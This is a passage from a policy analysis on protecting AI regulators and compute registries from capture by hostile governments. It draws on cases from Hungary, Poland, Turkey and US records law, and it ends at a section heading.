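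Expert forecasts are one substitute. In July, political scientists surveyed by Bright Line Watch gave, on average, a 27 percent chance that the United States would have unfair elections and weak checks in 2032, and an 8 percent chance that its leaders could not be voted out at all. The total of 35 percent is many times what Treisman's rates imply, but it isn't a forecast of new failures, because 41 percent of the same experts thought the country already had unfair elections and weak checks. The experts have also tended to be too pessimistic, including about the midterms, and the survey's organizers correct some of their forecasts for this.

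The forecasts suggest that the risk is uneven over time. The experts expected a democracy rating of 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, and 49 if a Republican endorsed by Trump wins. If they are right, much of the risk depends on a few elections, whereas a constant yearly rate spreads it evenly across all years. The formula still gives a usable total over twenty years, but a poor estimate for any particular year.

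The likelihood of misuse without breakdown should be estimated separately, and past American administrations can serve as the reference class. If Nixon's is the only one since 1950 to have seriously used federal agencies against opponents, the rate is one onset in 76 years, which implies a 23 percent chance of another in the next twenty years. Counting the current administration as a second case raises that to 41 percent. The case for counting it rests partly on Judge Lin's finding of retaliation against Anthropic, though the D.C. Circuit read the dispute differently. Bright Line Watch also tracks executive directives that target the president's critics, and forecasters expect more of them in 2027 and 2028. A lower threshold for misuse would add earlier presidents, since the Senate's Church Committee found in 1976 that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's had let agencies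 handle political intelligence. Estimates based on one or two cases are very rough, but these are far above any estimate for breakdown.

Each probability should be multiplied by the harm of the outcome it describes. The 41 percent chance of misuse should not be multiplied by the harm of a dictatorship, and a low chance of breakdown does not mean that nobody will abuse a permit. Suppose, for illustration, that breakdown has a 5 percent chance and would add 100 units of harm, while misuse without breakdown has a 30 percent chance and would add 5 units. The expected harm is 5 plus 1.5 units, so the control regime is worth having only if it prevents more than 6.5 units of harm. Breakdown accounts for most of the expected harm in this example, but it would account for less than misuse if its probability were below 1.5 percent.

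### Whether AI changes the risk

Historical rates will underestimate the risk if AI lets a leader replace the officials who might refuse his orders. Mass job losses could add to the danger, since recessions have coincided with democratic breakdowns in the past.

Faster growth, by contrast, would suggest a lower risk. In Treisman's Polity model, each extra percentage point of growth was associated with about an 8 percent lower risk. Part of the usual explanation is that richer populations are better educated and connected, and so harder to control. AI could strengthen that effect by helping journalists, courts and opposition parties scrutinize the government.

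Higher income may protect democracy only when it comes from the population's own work. Governments funded by oil have less need to bargain with taxpayers. Treisman found that larger oil and gas revenues were associated with a higher risk of democratic failure in Freedom House data, though his other datasets showed no clear effect. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that income from AI could work like oil money, because a state that taxes a few data centers depends less on its workers. If they are right, a country could become much richer from AI without reducing its risk of democratic failure.

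Nobody can yet estimate from past cases how much AI changes the risk of a hostile government, so it is better to try several values. A yearly risk of 0.5 percent amounts to about 10 percent over twenty years. That twenty-year risk falls to about 5 percent if AI halves the yearly risk, and rises to 26 percent if AI triples it.

The probability and the harm are also likely to rise together, because the same advances that make a takeover easier make control over AI more valuable to whoever takes over. Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes that capable. If it does, p is 20 percent and H is 100; if not, p is 5 percent and H is 10. The expected harm is then about 10, whereas multiplying the average probability by the average harm gives only about 7. S would probably rise as well, since more capable systems are more dangerous in the hands of criminals or foreign states.

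## Testing whether an independent regulator would stay independent

A common proposal for keeping powers over AI out of a hostile government's hands is to give them to an independent regulator, a public body that ministers cannot instruct and whose leaders they cannot dismiss at will. The proposal fails if the governing party takes control of the regulator, which is known as political capture. Elected governments in Hungary, Poland and Turkey have captured independent bodies since 2010. They mostly used laws and decrees, and each method got around a different protection.

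### Abolishing an office to remove its head

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection commissioner in 2008 for a six-year term. The law allowed his early removal only on narrow grounds, such as long incapacity, a criminal conviction or a conflict of interest, according to SCL's *Data Protection Independence for Supervisors*. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party, which took office in May 2010, ended his term two years and nine months early without trying to prove any of these. Its new constitution replaced the commissioner's office with a new authority on January 1, 2012, and the country's president chose someone else to lead it, as Daily News Hungary's *Hungary violates EU law on ending data protection ombudsman's contract* reports.

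Hungarian civil liberties groups had warned that the European Commission would sue, according to HCLU's *The Hungarian data protection authority was conceived in sin*. The Commission did sue, and it won. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), case C-288/12, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a country may reorganize its authorities, but held that it must let a supervisor serve the full term, because a supervisor who fears losing the post may start obeying the government in advance. The ruling came 27 months after Jóri lost his office and five months before his term would have ended, and he did not get the job back.

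Other governments have also cut officials' terms short by reorganizing the bodies they served on. Slovakia dissolved its public broadcaster in 2024 and founded a new one, which ended the director's term. Spain merged its telecoms regulator into a larger authority in 2013, and the EU court later held that a merger alone does not justify dismissing a regulator's members early. Governments often have good reasons for mergers, so the warning sign is a clause that ends the current members' terms on the day the new law takes effect.

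### Filling every seat for nine years

In April 2010, Fidesz and its ally, the Christian Democratic KDNP, won more than two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament. According to an expert analysis for the Council of Europe, they passed two new media acts within eight or nine months. The second, *Act CLXXXV of 2010 on Media Services and Mass Communication* (2010), is still the basis of Hungarian broadcasting law, though parliament has amended it heavily.

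A Media Council replaced Hungary's broadcasting board. All its members were Fidesz nominees, and the prime minister appointed its chair, a former Fidesz member of parliament, according to Media Landscapes' *Regulatory authorities*. Members served nine-year terms, longer than two parliaments. Their election required two-thirds of the votes cast in parliament, a rule that normally makes parties compromise, but Fidesz had enough votes on its own. Index's *Top media authority of Hungary ruled by Fidesz for nine more years* (2019) reports that when the seats came up again in December 2019, the governing majority on the nominating committee rejected every opposition candidate.

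In September 2020 Hungary's Media Council refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a talk station critical of the government, citing repeated administrative failures such as late reports on its music quotas. The station lost its frequency in February 2021. Most of the council's influence was harder to see. In 2015 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned that control of money and appointments in public broadcasting allowed "covert intrusion" into journalists' freedom. Courts could not prevent this because there was no formal order to review. A captured AI regulator could similarly put pressure on developers by requesting further tests instead of issuing a formal order.

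Fidesz sometimes bypassed even the regulators it had influence over. In 2018 the owners of more than 400 pro-government media outlets gave them to a single foundation. The government declared the merger to be of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by the competition authority.

### Creating a rival body

Poland's constitution names the National Broadcasting Council, so the Law and Justice party (PiS), which took office in November 2015, could not abolish it with an ordinary law. Instead, PiS took away the council's power to appoint the boards of public television and radio. Within two months of taking office, it passed a law giving that power to the treasury minister. In June 2016, another law transferred the power to a new National Media Council. Parliament's lower house, which PiS controlled, elects three of the new council's five members, and the president chooses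 the other two from opposition nominees, so PiS had a majority.

The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in December 2016 that lawmakers could not exclude the older council from these appointments, but parliament left the new council in place. By then PiS controlled the older council too, because the terms of all five members had ended in 2016 and the party held the presidency and both chambers of parliament, which appoint the members. Staggered terms would have left some members in office for several more years.

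The older council later showed that a licensing body can put pressure on a company by delaying a decision. TVN24, an American-owned news channel, applied in February 2020 to renew its licence. The council approved the renewal in September 2021, four days before the old licence expired. The channel had meanwhile obtained a Dutch licence, which would have let it keep broadcasting to Poland under EU rules. Without the Dutch licence, the channel would have had much more reason to soften its coverage.

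PiS also captured the tribunal that should have reviewed these laws. European Pravda's *Як політична боротьба у Польщі паралізувала Конституційний суд* (2026), a summary of an article by the Polish journalist Marcin Terlik, describes how the rival Civic Platform gave PiS an opportunity to do so. Civic Platform expected to lose the 2015 election and had parliament elect five judges, including replacements for judges whose terms ended only after that election. PiS annulled all five appointments and put in its own candidates. The tribunal held that three of the original five were lawful, but the government ignored the decision and stopped publishing rulings it disliked. By the end of 2016, the tribunal had a president widely seen as compliant.

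The government could do this because it controlled the official journal in which rulings had to appear. An AI regulator's decisions should take effect when the regulator publishes them, so that a ministry cannot block them by withholding publication.

### Supervising agencies from a ministry, then from the presidency

Turkey strengthened its independent regulators for banking, energy and other markets around the time of its 2001 financial crisis, partly to satisfy the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Union. *The Politics of De-delegation* (Işık Özel, 2012) traces how the governing AKP later took this authority back. The IMF programme ended in 2008, and hopes of joining the EU were fading.

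In August 2011 the cabinet issued Decree-Law 649, which let ministers inspect all activities and transactions of the agencies attached to their ministries. Agency members now had to expect that a minister could examine any file, including one about a company he wanted to help or punish. The agencies kept their names, boards and fixed terms, so someone who read only their founding laws would have missed the change.

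Turkey's presidential system, which took effect in July 2018, gave President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan sole power to appoint the heads and members of most regulatory boards. New decrees also removed the fixed term that the central bank's law had guaranteed its governor. Erdoğan dismissed one governor in July 2019, another in November 2020, and a third in March 2021, two days after that governor raised interest rates.

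Seats for the opposition were a weak safeguard in Turkey. Parliament still elects the broadcasting council's members in proportion to party strength, so the opposition always has seats. Opposition members can publish dissents and alert journalists, but the majority outvotes them, and in 2019 it expelled one.

The government also put an existing agency, the Savings Deposit Insurance Fund, to a new use. The fund existed to repay customers of failed banks, and it could seize and sell the bank owners' other companies to recover the money. In 2007 it took over the newspaper *Sabah* and the television channel ATV on those grounds. It sold them to the only bidder, a group whose chief executive was Erdoğan's son-in-law, and two state banks lent the group much of the price.

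After the failed coup of July 2016, courts put trustees in charge of companies accused of links to Fethullah Gülen, the cleric the government blamed for it. An emergency decree that September transferred the trustees' powers to the fund, which was running about a thousand companies by 2018. In September 2025 the fund took control of another 121, including the news channel Habertürk, during a criminal investigation of their owner.

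Some of these owners may have committed crimes, and the fund needed its original powers to deal with bank failures. But because the fund already had managers, sale procedures and authority over private firms, the government only had to widen the list of firms it covered. A regulator that could take over a failing AI laboratory, for example to secure its model weights, would have a similar capacity. Its statute would need to define failure in technical terms and limit how long the regulator could stay in charge.

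### When a captured body outlasts its patrons

Long terms and supermajority rules, which are supposed to protect a regulator from the next government, also protect anyone a hostile government has already installed there.

PiS lost its majority in October 2023. Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December but lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override vetoes by President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally. PiS also still controlled the National Media Council, which appointed the boards of the public broadcasters. Tusk's culture minister bypassed the council by using company law to dismiss the boards, then put the broadcasters into liquidation after Duda vetoed their funding.

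In January 2024 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that only the National Media Council could dismiss board members, according to tportal's *Najviši poljski sud odbacio plan vlade da likvidira javne medije*. The ministry called the ruling invalid because PiS had appointed some of the judges improperly. tportal also reports that the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights doubted the minister's method, so the objections did not come only from PiS supporters.

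The older broadcasting council was harder to bypass. Its chairman, Maciej Świrski, kept licence-fee money from the public broadcasters by depositing it with a court. Parliament voted to suspend him in July 2025, 19 months after the change of government. In Magyar Nemzet's *Romanowski* (2025), a former deputy justice minister under PiS calls the suspension an attack on press freedom and points out that the tribunal had required a three-fifths majority for such a vote. His account is partisan, but the rule he cites would matter to a future opposition too.

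The tribunal was still in dispute three years after PiS lost power. In March 2026 parliament elected six judges to vacant seats. President Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS had backed, accepted the oaths of only two. The other four took theirs before parliament's leaders, but the tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, would not let them hear cases, according to ČT24's *Polská ústavní krize. Jak reagovaly evropské instituce?* The Venice Commission said in October that Poland's president had no power to second-guess parliament's choice.

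UA.News' *Judge says Tribunal head did not hear citizens' complaints* reports that on October 30 a judge from the other camp declared herself in charge, and Święczkowski called her group usurpers. Deutschlandfunk's *Polen* (2026) reports that the tribunal's assembly of judges lifted his immunity from prosecution in November, and that he rejected that decision as well. A company with a constitutional complaint against a regulator would not have known which judges could decide it.

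Hungary's new government moved much faster because it had more votes. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a two-thirds majority in April 2026, and Magyar immediately told officials he considered political appointees to resign. Origo's *Reagált az NMHH, miután Magyar Péter távozásra szólította fel a Médiahatóság elnökét* (2026) reports the media authority's reply that its president, András Koltay, had a nine-year mandate until December 2030. An amendment to the media law ended Koltay's separate mandate as chair of the Media Council on June 27, according to 24.hu's *Szombaton megszűnik a közmédia vezetőinek megbízatása* (2026). Four days later, less than two months into the new government, Magyar announced Koltay's dismissal from the authority too, more than four years before his mandate there was due to end (444's *Magyar Péter javaslatára felmentik az NMHH elnökét* (2026)).

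This was close to what Fidesz had done to Jóri, with two differences. The departing council members received a year's pay, about 145 million forints in all, according to 444's *145 milliós lelépési pénzt kaptak a Médiatanács volt tagjai* (2026). Parliament also replaced a one-party council with one to which both sides nominate members. Those are improvements, but a council member deciding a case in 2029 will still know that a new majority can end his term by law.

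The government then amended the constitution to remove President Tamás Sulyok and make constitutional judges retire at 70. Parliament passed the amendment by 139 votes to six in July, with Fidesz boycotting the vote (CNA's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*). Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) agreed that Fidesz had packed state institutions, but objected that the plan lacked due process and that the public had only five days to comment. It compared the retirement rule with one Fidesz used against judges in 2011. The government could have tried to impeach Sulyok instead, but the constitutional court would have conducted that process.

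András Baka, a former Supreme Court president whose term Fidesz cut short, defended Magyar's approach, provided it opens the way to a new constitutional order (Pro TV, *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*). The Venice Commission is to consider the matter on December 11 and 12, 2026 (Sereg, 2026, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*).

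### What Hungary's new rules do and leave undone

The new Media Council has seven seats. The governing party nominates three members, the opposition nominates three, and a parliamentary committee picks a candidate for president through open competition (HVG, *Elmondta a Tisza, miért maradt ki a MÚOSZ*, 2026). Industry associations take part in the committee's discussions, but the largest journalists' union does not, because the law admits only bodies that have had a co-regulation contract with the media authority for at least two years. The president serves five years, and the other members serve four years or until the next parliament convenes, whichever is sooner.

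Parliament must still approve every nominee by two-thirds of those present, which gives the governing party a veto over the opposition's choices. On September 22 parliament elected the media lawyer Gábor Polyák as president, along with the three Tisza nominees and one from Mi Hazánk, a far-right opposition party. It rejected the Fidesz and KDNP nominees. Mi Hazánk's leader claimed Magyar had told his own party's members at the last minute to vote against them, according to ma.hu's *Megválasztották a médiatanács elnökét és négy tagját* (2026).

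Parliament rejected the same two nominees by a wider margin on October 13 (Infostart, *Lezajlott a szavazás a Médiatanács tagjairól, a Fidesz és a KDNP kivonult*, 2026). Six days later a committee unanimously backed a new KDNP nominee but turned down a new one from Fidesz (Gondola, *Médiatanács*, 2026). Tisza may have had sound objections to particular people, but if the governing party can keep refusing nominees, the opposition's right to propose names doesn't guarantee it a seat. A statute for an AI regulator could give the opposition's nominee the seat automatically unless an independent panel finds the person unqualified.

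With the shorter terms, Tisza cannot leave six members in place for years after losing an election, as Fidesz could. But all six seats will open at once after the 2030 election, and a hostile party that won a two-thirds majority could fill them in a few weeks. Staggered terms would slow that party down, but they would also keep some of the old government's appointees in office for longer. A reasonable compromise is to replace a third of the members every two years and give nobody a term much longer than one parliament.

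Tisza has also used some entrenchment itself. The July amendment reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority to change, which makes it easier for a later government with an ordinary majority to reverse Tisza's choices. But Qazinform's *Hungarian parliament votes to remove president as sweeping constitutional reform begins* reports that the amendment created an office to recover stolen state assets, whose leaders parliament elects by a two-thirds vote for six-year terms.

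### Regulators that resisted

Hungary, Poland and Turkey are standard cases because capture happened there. They show how governments capture institutions, but not how often governments fail or which safeguards work, since a country where safeguards prevented capture would not have become a standard case. All three governing parties also held power for at least eight years. Broadcasters and courts influence elections directly, so a party may want to capture them more than it would want to capture a technical regulator.

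Bodies that held out therefore deserve as much attention, including some under the same governments. András Simor was governor of Hungary's central bank when Fidesz took office. The government cut his pay by about three-quarters and planned to merge the bank with another regulator under a new head. The European Commission and the IMF, from which Hungary wanted a loan, objected, and the government dropped the merger. Simor served until his term ended in March 2013, 33 months after the change of government. But parliament had filled four of the seven seats on the interest-rate council in 2011, and from August 2012 those four members outvoted him.

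Poland's human rights ombudsman, Adam Bodnar, criticized PiS throughout his five-year term, even though parliament cut his budget within months. PiS could not choose his successor alone, because both chambers had to agree and the opposition had won the Senate in 2019. The law kept him in office until he was replaced, so he stayed ten months past the end of his term, until July 2021. PiS removed him only by having the tribunal strike down that rule, and it still had to accept a successor whom the Senate would approve.

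Brazil's health regulator, Anvisa, approved Covid vaccines for children in December 2021 against the wishes of President Jair Bolsonaro, who demanded the names of the officials responsible. Its head, whom Bolsonaro had appointed, publicly told him to produce evidence of wrongdoing or retract his insinuations. The directors served fixed, staggered five-year terms, and Bolsonaro did not control Congress securely enough to rewrite the law. The regulator's leadership was still in place when he left office a year later.

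In each of these cases, someone outside the government's control could punish the government for attacking the regulator or block its next step. These were foreign lenders for Simor, the Senate for Bodnar, and Congress for Anvisa. These three cases were also picked for their outcome, so they don't prove the point, but the contrast between Jóri and Simor is informative because both faced the same government with the same two-thirds majority.

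Larger studies suggest that formal protections help make regulators independent but also encourage governments to appoint political allies. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop (2013) found in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* that agencies with more independence on paper also tended to have more in practice. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) examined 700 senior appointments at more than 100 West European regulators in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*. He found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job where the agency was formally more independent. Ministers who cannot give a regulator orders have more reason to choose someone who will do what they want without being told.

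### Six questions to ask about a proposed AI regulator

The table restates the methods as questions for a drafter. Each interval starts when the governing party took office, except in the last row. The intervals make the safeguards look stronger than they are, since a new government has other business and may not try to defeat them at once.

| Question | Early sign | What stood in the way, and for how long |
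|---|---|---|
| Can a government abolish and refound the body? | A reorganization bill ends current terms | Hungary's data commissioner: fixed term and narrow grounds for removal, 19 months |
| Can it cut the budget? | A cut in funds or pay follows an unwelcome decision | Poland's ombudsman: nothing effective, a few months |
| Can it remove the head? | Leaders demand a resignation, or a decree deletes the fixed term | Hungary's central bank: a fixed term with foreign backing, 33 months |
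| Can it override decisions? | A ministry grants exemptions or stops publishing rulings | Poland's Constitutional Tribunal: constitutional status, 13 months until it had a compliant president |
| Can it create a rival? | A bill moves one function, such as appointments, elsewhere | Poland's broadcasting council: constitutional status, under two months |
| Can it replace the staff? | New rules allow dismissal without cause | Turkey after the 2016 coup attempt: little, with mass dismissals starting within days |

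Turkey's regulators stayed partly independent of ministers for nearly nine years before the 2011 decree, probably because the government needed the IMF's money and wanted to join the EU. Allies that supply a smaller country's chips might protect its AI regulator in a similar way. The United States does not depend on anyone in that way, and because the president can dismiss agency heads, a fixed term may give them no protection.

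The value of a delay depends on how long the hostile government lasts. Fidesz governed for 16 years, so the 19 months before Jóri's removal covered about a tenth of its time in power. Bodnar stayed in office for 68 of the 97 months that PiS governed, or about 70 percent. An American president limited to one four-year term would have only 15 months to use a captured regulator after a 33-month delay. A drafter could count this shorter period as a reduction in H, the added harm, though a hostile government might do most of its damage in the last months before an election.

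The Commerce Department's testing center for AI models shows how little protection a body has without a statute. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its priorities toward national security and American competitiveness. This was an ordinary policy change rather than capture, and the center had no power to stop a model. But a secretary could do the same for worse reasons, so Congress would need to establish the center in statute before giving it the power to license.

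A board can also stop working without anyone attacking it. UA.News' *Poland's National Media Council halted after chairman's arrest* reports that the council, which appoints supervisory boards for public broadcasters, has done nothing since September 2026 because only its chairman can call a meeting and he is in custody. Letting any two members call a meeting would have avoided this. A government could also deliberately stop an AI regulator from acting by leaving seats empty until it lacked a quorum. If the law bans unlicensed models, this would stop every new release, but if applications succeed automatically after a deadline, dangerous models would get through. The law could instead send overdue applications to a court or to a panel of the regulator's senior technical staff, so that nobody gains control over releases by keeping the board from meeting.

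## Deciding what a compute registry records

Anyone who captures a regulator also gets its files. If appointment rules fail to keep the wrong people out, the only safe information is what the regulator never collected or has already destroyed. But a registry that holds too little will not help inspectors find a dangerous project, so the drafter has to decide whether to include each field.

| Information | Safety purpose | Possible misuse |
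|---|---|---|
| Chip serial numbers | Trace smuggled or stolen chips | Find out who supplied a disfavoured group |
| Owners | Know who must answer for a site | Choose companies to threaten |
| Locations | Inspect sites; check that exported chips have not moved | Raid a site or cut off its power |
| Large training runs | Find developers who avoid safety rules | Pass a developer's plans to a favoured competitor |
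| Cloud customers | Catch someone who splits a large run among several providers | Find newsrooms, campaigns and opposition parties |

Companies already hold much of the information a compute registry would record. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud providers record chip types, chip-hours, network layout and power draw for billing and fraud detection. What a registry contains therefore depends less on the state of the technology than on the choice of which records go to the government.

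Software that guesses what a customer is doing is less reliable. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but in clouds where nobody was trying to fool them. Suppose such a classifier were 95 percent accurate for every kind of job, and one job in 100 was a large training run. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. About five out of six flagged jobs would not be large training runs, but officials would have a reason to investigate the customers behind all of them.

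### Location checks and customer checks

Congress is close to authorizing a registry of exported chips. The *Chip Security Act* (Cotton, 2025) would have required location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and Huizenga offered a similar text that June in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to put the measure in the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

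Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a way of detecting diverted chips. It could choose on-site audits, statements from trusted American companies, or "pings", in which a chip replies to a server at a known location and the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States.

The text also lets the department keep a record of the location and "current end-user" of each exported chip. It does not define end-user, so the record could be a list of sites, if the term means the company running a data center, or a list of customers, if it means whoever rents the chips. The text sets no minimum number of chips and no date for deletion. Its confidentiality rule comes from export law, which mainly restricts disclosure to the public rather than sharing among agencies.

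Under another clause, nothing in the section directs the department to require a kill switch. That is weaker than banning such a requirement, because a secretary who wanted one could look for authority elsewhere, and the same clause preserves the department's other powers.

Some supporters of the Act want a fuller record. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that the department should have to keep one because it would help verify a future treaty. She also objects that "periodic" inspections give smugglers time to move the chips, and proposes making the inspections random.

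There is less dispute than before about whether pings are practical. The chip industry's association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It sends its data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to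 TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A private location record therefore exists before any statute requires one.

Customer checks are already law, for now. A Commerce Department rule in force since November 19 requires a licence to supply chips to any data center that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The rule also covers subsidiaries, so a data center has to ask who owns its customers. Chip suppliers must obtain and keep records of those checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The department presumes that a supplier knows of a forbidden use if the data center will not provide the information, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

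Companies keep these records, but a department that can demand them does not need its own copy. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It then issued the rule without waiting for the bill to pass.

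### Official records put to new uses

From the 1930s, the Netherlands kept a card on every resident that listed their religion. Germany invaded in May 1940, and in January 1941 the occupation authorities ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register. Dutch officials used the returns and the existing cards to prepare lists. Jacob Lentz, who headed the inspectorate of the registers, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. About 73 percent of Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with about 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France. The registers explain only part of the difference, because the Netherlands had a harsher occupation government than its neighbours and few escape routes.

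American census law forbade officials to release individual answers. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau gave the Army counts of Japanese Americans for areas as small as city blocks, which helped the Army remove them from the West Coast. This did not break the rule, since the counts contained no names. In March 1942 Congress suspended the rule for war purposes. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson found documents showing that in August 1943 the Treasury secretary asked for the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The bureau supplied 79 names a week later.

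Congress made tax returns confidential in 1976, partly because President Nixon had tried to misuse them. The law has an exception for criminal investigations, part of which lets an agency get some information, including an address, without a judge's order. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed to use this exception to find immigrants the government wanted to deport. One acting head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had retired in February after resisting an earlier request. The IRS's top lawyer lost his post in March, and the next acting head resigned after the agreement. In August the IRS handed over about 47,000 addresses.

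The courts have disagreed about the tax data. In May 2025 a judge refused to block the data-sharing agreement, and an appeals court upheld that decision in February 2026. In a separate case, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked the sharing in November 2025, 106 days after the transfer. She later found that the sharing had broken the law about 42,700 times, because immigration officials had not supplied the valid address required with each request. Her rulings could restrict further use of the data, but immigration officials had already seen it.

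| Records | Barrier | How officials got past it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch population cards | Dutch law | The occupier issued a decree | 8 months from the invasion |
| US census answers | Confidentiality statute | Congress suspended it | 110 days from Pearl Harbor |
| US tax addresses | Confidentiality statute | Officials read an exception broadly | 77 days from the inauguration to the agreement; 199 to the transfer |

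These cases are well known because the barriers failed. Refusals get less attention, but there have been several. The Census Bureau gave up names in 1943, but it protected them when the statute was in force. In 1947, the year the wartime exception ended, it rejected the attorney general's request for information about suspected communists. In 1980 FBI agents arrived at a census office in Colorado with a search warrant, and a census employee held them off until senior officials settled the matter without releasing any confidential answers.

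In 2017 a presidential commission on election fraud asked the states for their voter files, including partial Social Security numbers. Most states withheld at least some of the data, and the president dissolved the commission in January 2018. The main obstacle was that dozens of separately elected officials held the records. That obstacle was not permanent. When the Justice Department began demanding voter lists again in 2025, some states complied, and the department sued states that refused.

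### Gun records that officials cannot search by name

The closest American precedent for a deliberately limited registry is federal gun law. Since the late 1970s Congress has barred the federal firearms bureau, the ATF, from spending money to centralize dealers' sales records. A 1986 law also forbids new rules that would create a registry of guns, owners or sales.

Dealers therefore keep the records themselves. When police find a gun at a crime scene, the ATF's tracing center asks the manufacturer which wholesaler bought it, then asks the wholesaler which dealer did, and the dealer looks up the buyer. Dealers who go out of business must send their files to the center, which had more than 900 million records by the end of 2021. The center stores most of them as images. Staff can page through a closed dealer's files but cannot search them by buyer's name.

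As a result, an ordinary trace can take a week or more, though the center can complete an urgent one in about a day. Investigators also cannot look up which guns a suspect has bought. A trace usually ends with the first buyer, who may have sold the gun years ago.

The ATF has mostly kept to the restriction. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the bureau had broken it by keeping some dealers' data together on one of its own servers. The bureau deleted the data. It had also kept some buyers' names longer than its own policy allowed. The collection has grown, and since 2022 dealers have had to keep records indefinitely instead of for 20 years.

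A compute registry might not get the same protection. Gun owners are numerous and organized, and they watch the ATF closely, whereas few voters would notice a new column in a database of data centers. Storing records as images is a weaker barrier than it was in the 1980s, because modern software can read them. A government willing to ignore the ban could probably build a searchable index within months, but only from records that dealers had sent in.

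### Six choices in order

The registry's threshold for inclusion should depend on how much computing a dangerous training run needs. A run of 10^26 operations, the level in the 2023 order, would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds on Nvidia H100s, since each chip in a well-run cluster performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is about 29,000 chips for 100 days, or 8,000 for a year. A registry of sites with at least 2,000 such chips would miss the run only if the developer spread it over four or more smaller sites for a whole year.

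The November rule has a much lower threshold, equal to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips would take more than ten years to complete the same run. A low threshold may suit a rule meant to deny computing power to China, but a safety registry that copied it would list many companies that could not build a frontier model. Sastry and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing which technologies to control. Newer chips do more work each, so a review is needed, and the threshold should measure computing capacity rather than the number of chips.

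Deciding how detailed the records should be is harder than removing names. The Army could use census block counts in 1942 because the blocks were small. Similarly, a table of computing capacity by town would identify the owner of a data center if it were the only one in town. This matters little for data centers, which officials can find anyway, but customer totals by industry and region could identify a newspaper if it were the only one renting a large cluster.

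If one government office holds all the records, they are easy to use for inspectors and for anyone who takes over the office. If many companies keep their own records, as gun dealers do, officials have to ask each company, and each has a chance to object. But if Nvidia holds the location record for most of the world's AI chips, officials need to persuade only one company. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump pressed Nvidia's directors in November to reinstate their chief executive, and they did. It would be better to leave customer records with the cloud providers and give the regulator only site totals.

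A compute registry should keep detailed records only as long as inspectors need them. The FBI must destroy its records of approved gun buyers within 24 hours, because the check is finished once the sale goes ahead. A training run can last months, so a compute registry needs to keep about a year of usage data, and perhaps hold it a few months longer so that inspectors can investigate. After that it could keep only yearly totals.

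The tax case shows the risk of linking records, since officials used an exception already in the law. A compute statute could bar immigration, tax and police agencies from using the registry unless they have a judge's order for a named suspect in a listed crime. It should also forbid bulk requests and require the regulator to log every search, so that an inspector general could see who looked up whom. A later legislature could repeal these limits, as Congress did for the census, but it would have to do so in public.

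Deleting the registry's records on a trigger is meant for the worst case. In March 1943 Dutch resistance members set fire to Amsterdam's population register. They destroyed only about 15 percent of the cards, deportations had been under way for eight months, and the Germans executed twelve of the people involved. In August 2021 the Taliban captured the Afghan government's payroll system for soldiers and police, which held their personal details, because officials had not erased it before Kabul fell. It is safer to encrypt the records with a key that expires by default, because nobody then has to act bravely in a crisis. The key would stay valid only if, for example, a court and a legislative committee both renewed it every three months.

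Automatic deletion has two drawbacks. A new government could order companies to report again, so deletion only protects old data and gains some time. It can also destroy evidence against officials. In November a House committee chairman published licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, which is now on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. The statute should therefore require the government to keep records of its own decisions permanently and delete only the data it collects about others.

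### The fewest fields that would reveal a hidden training run

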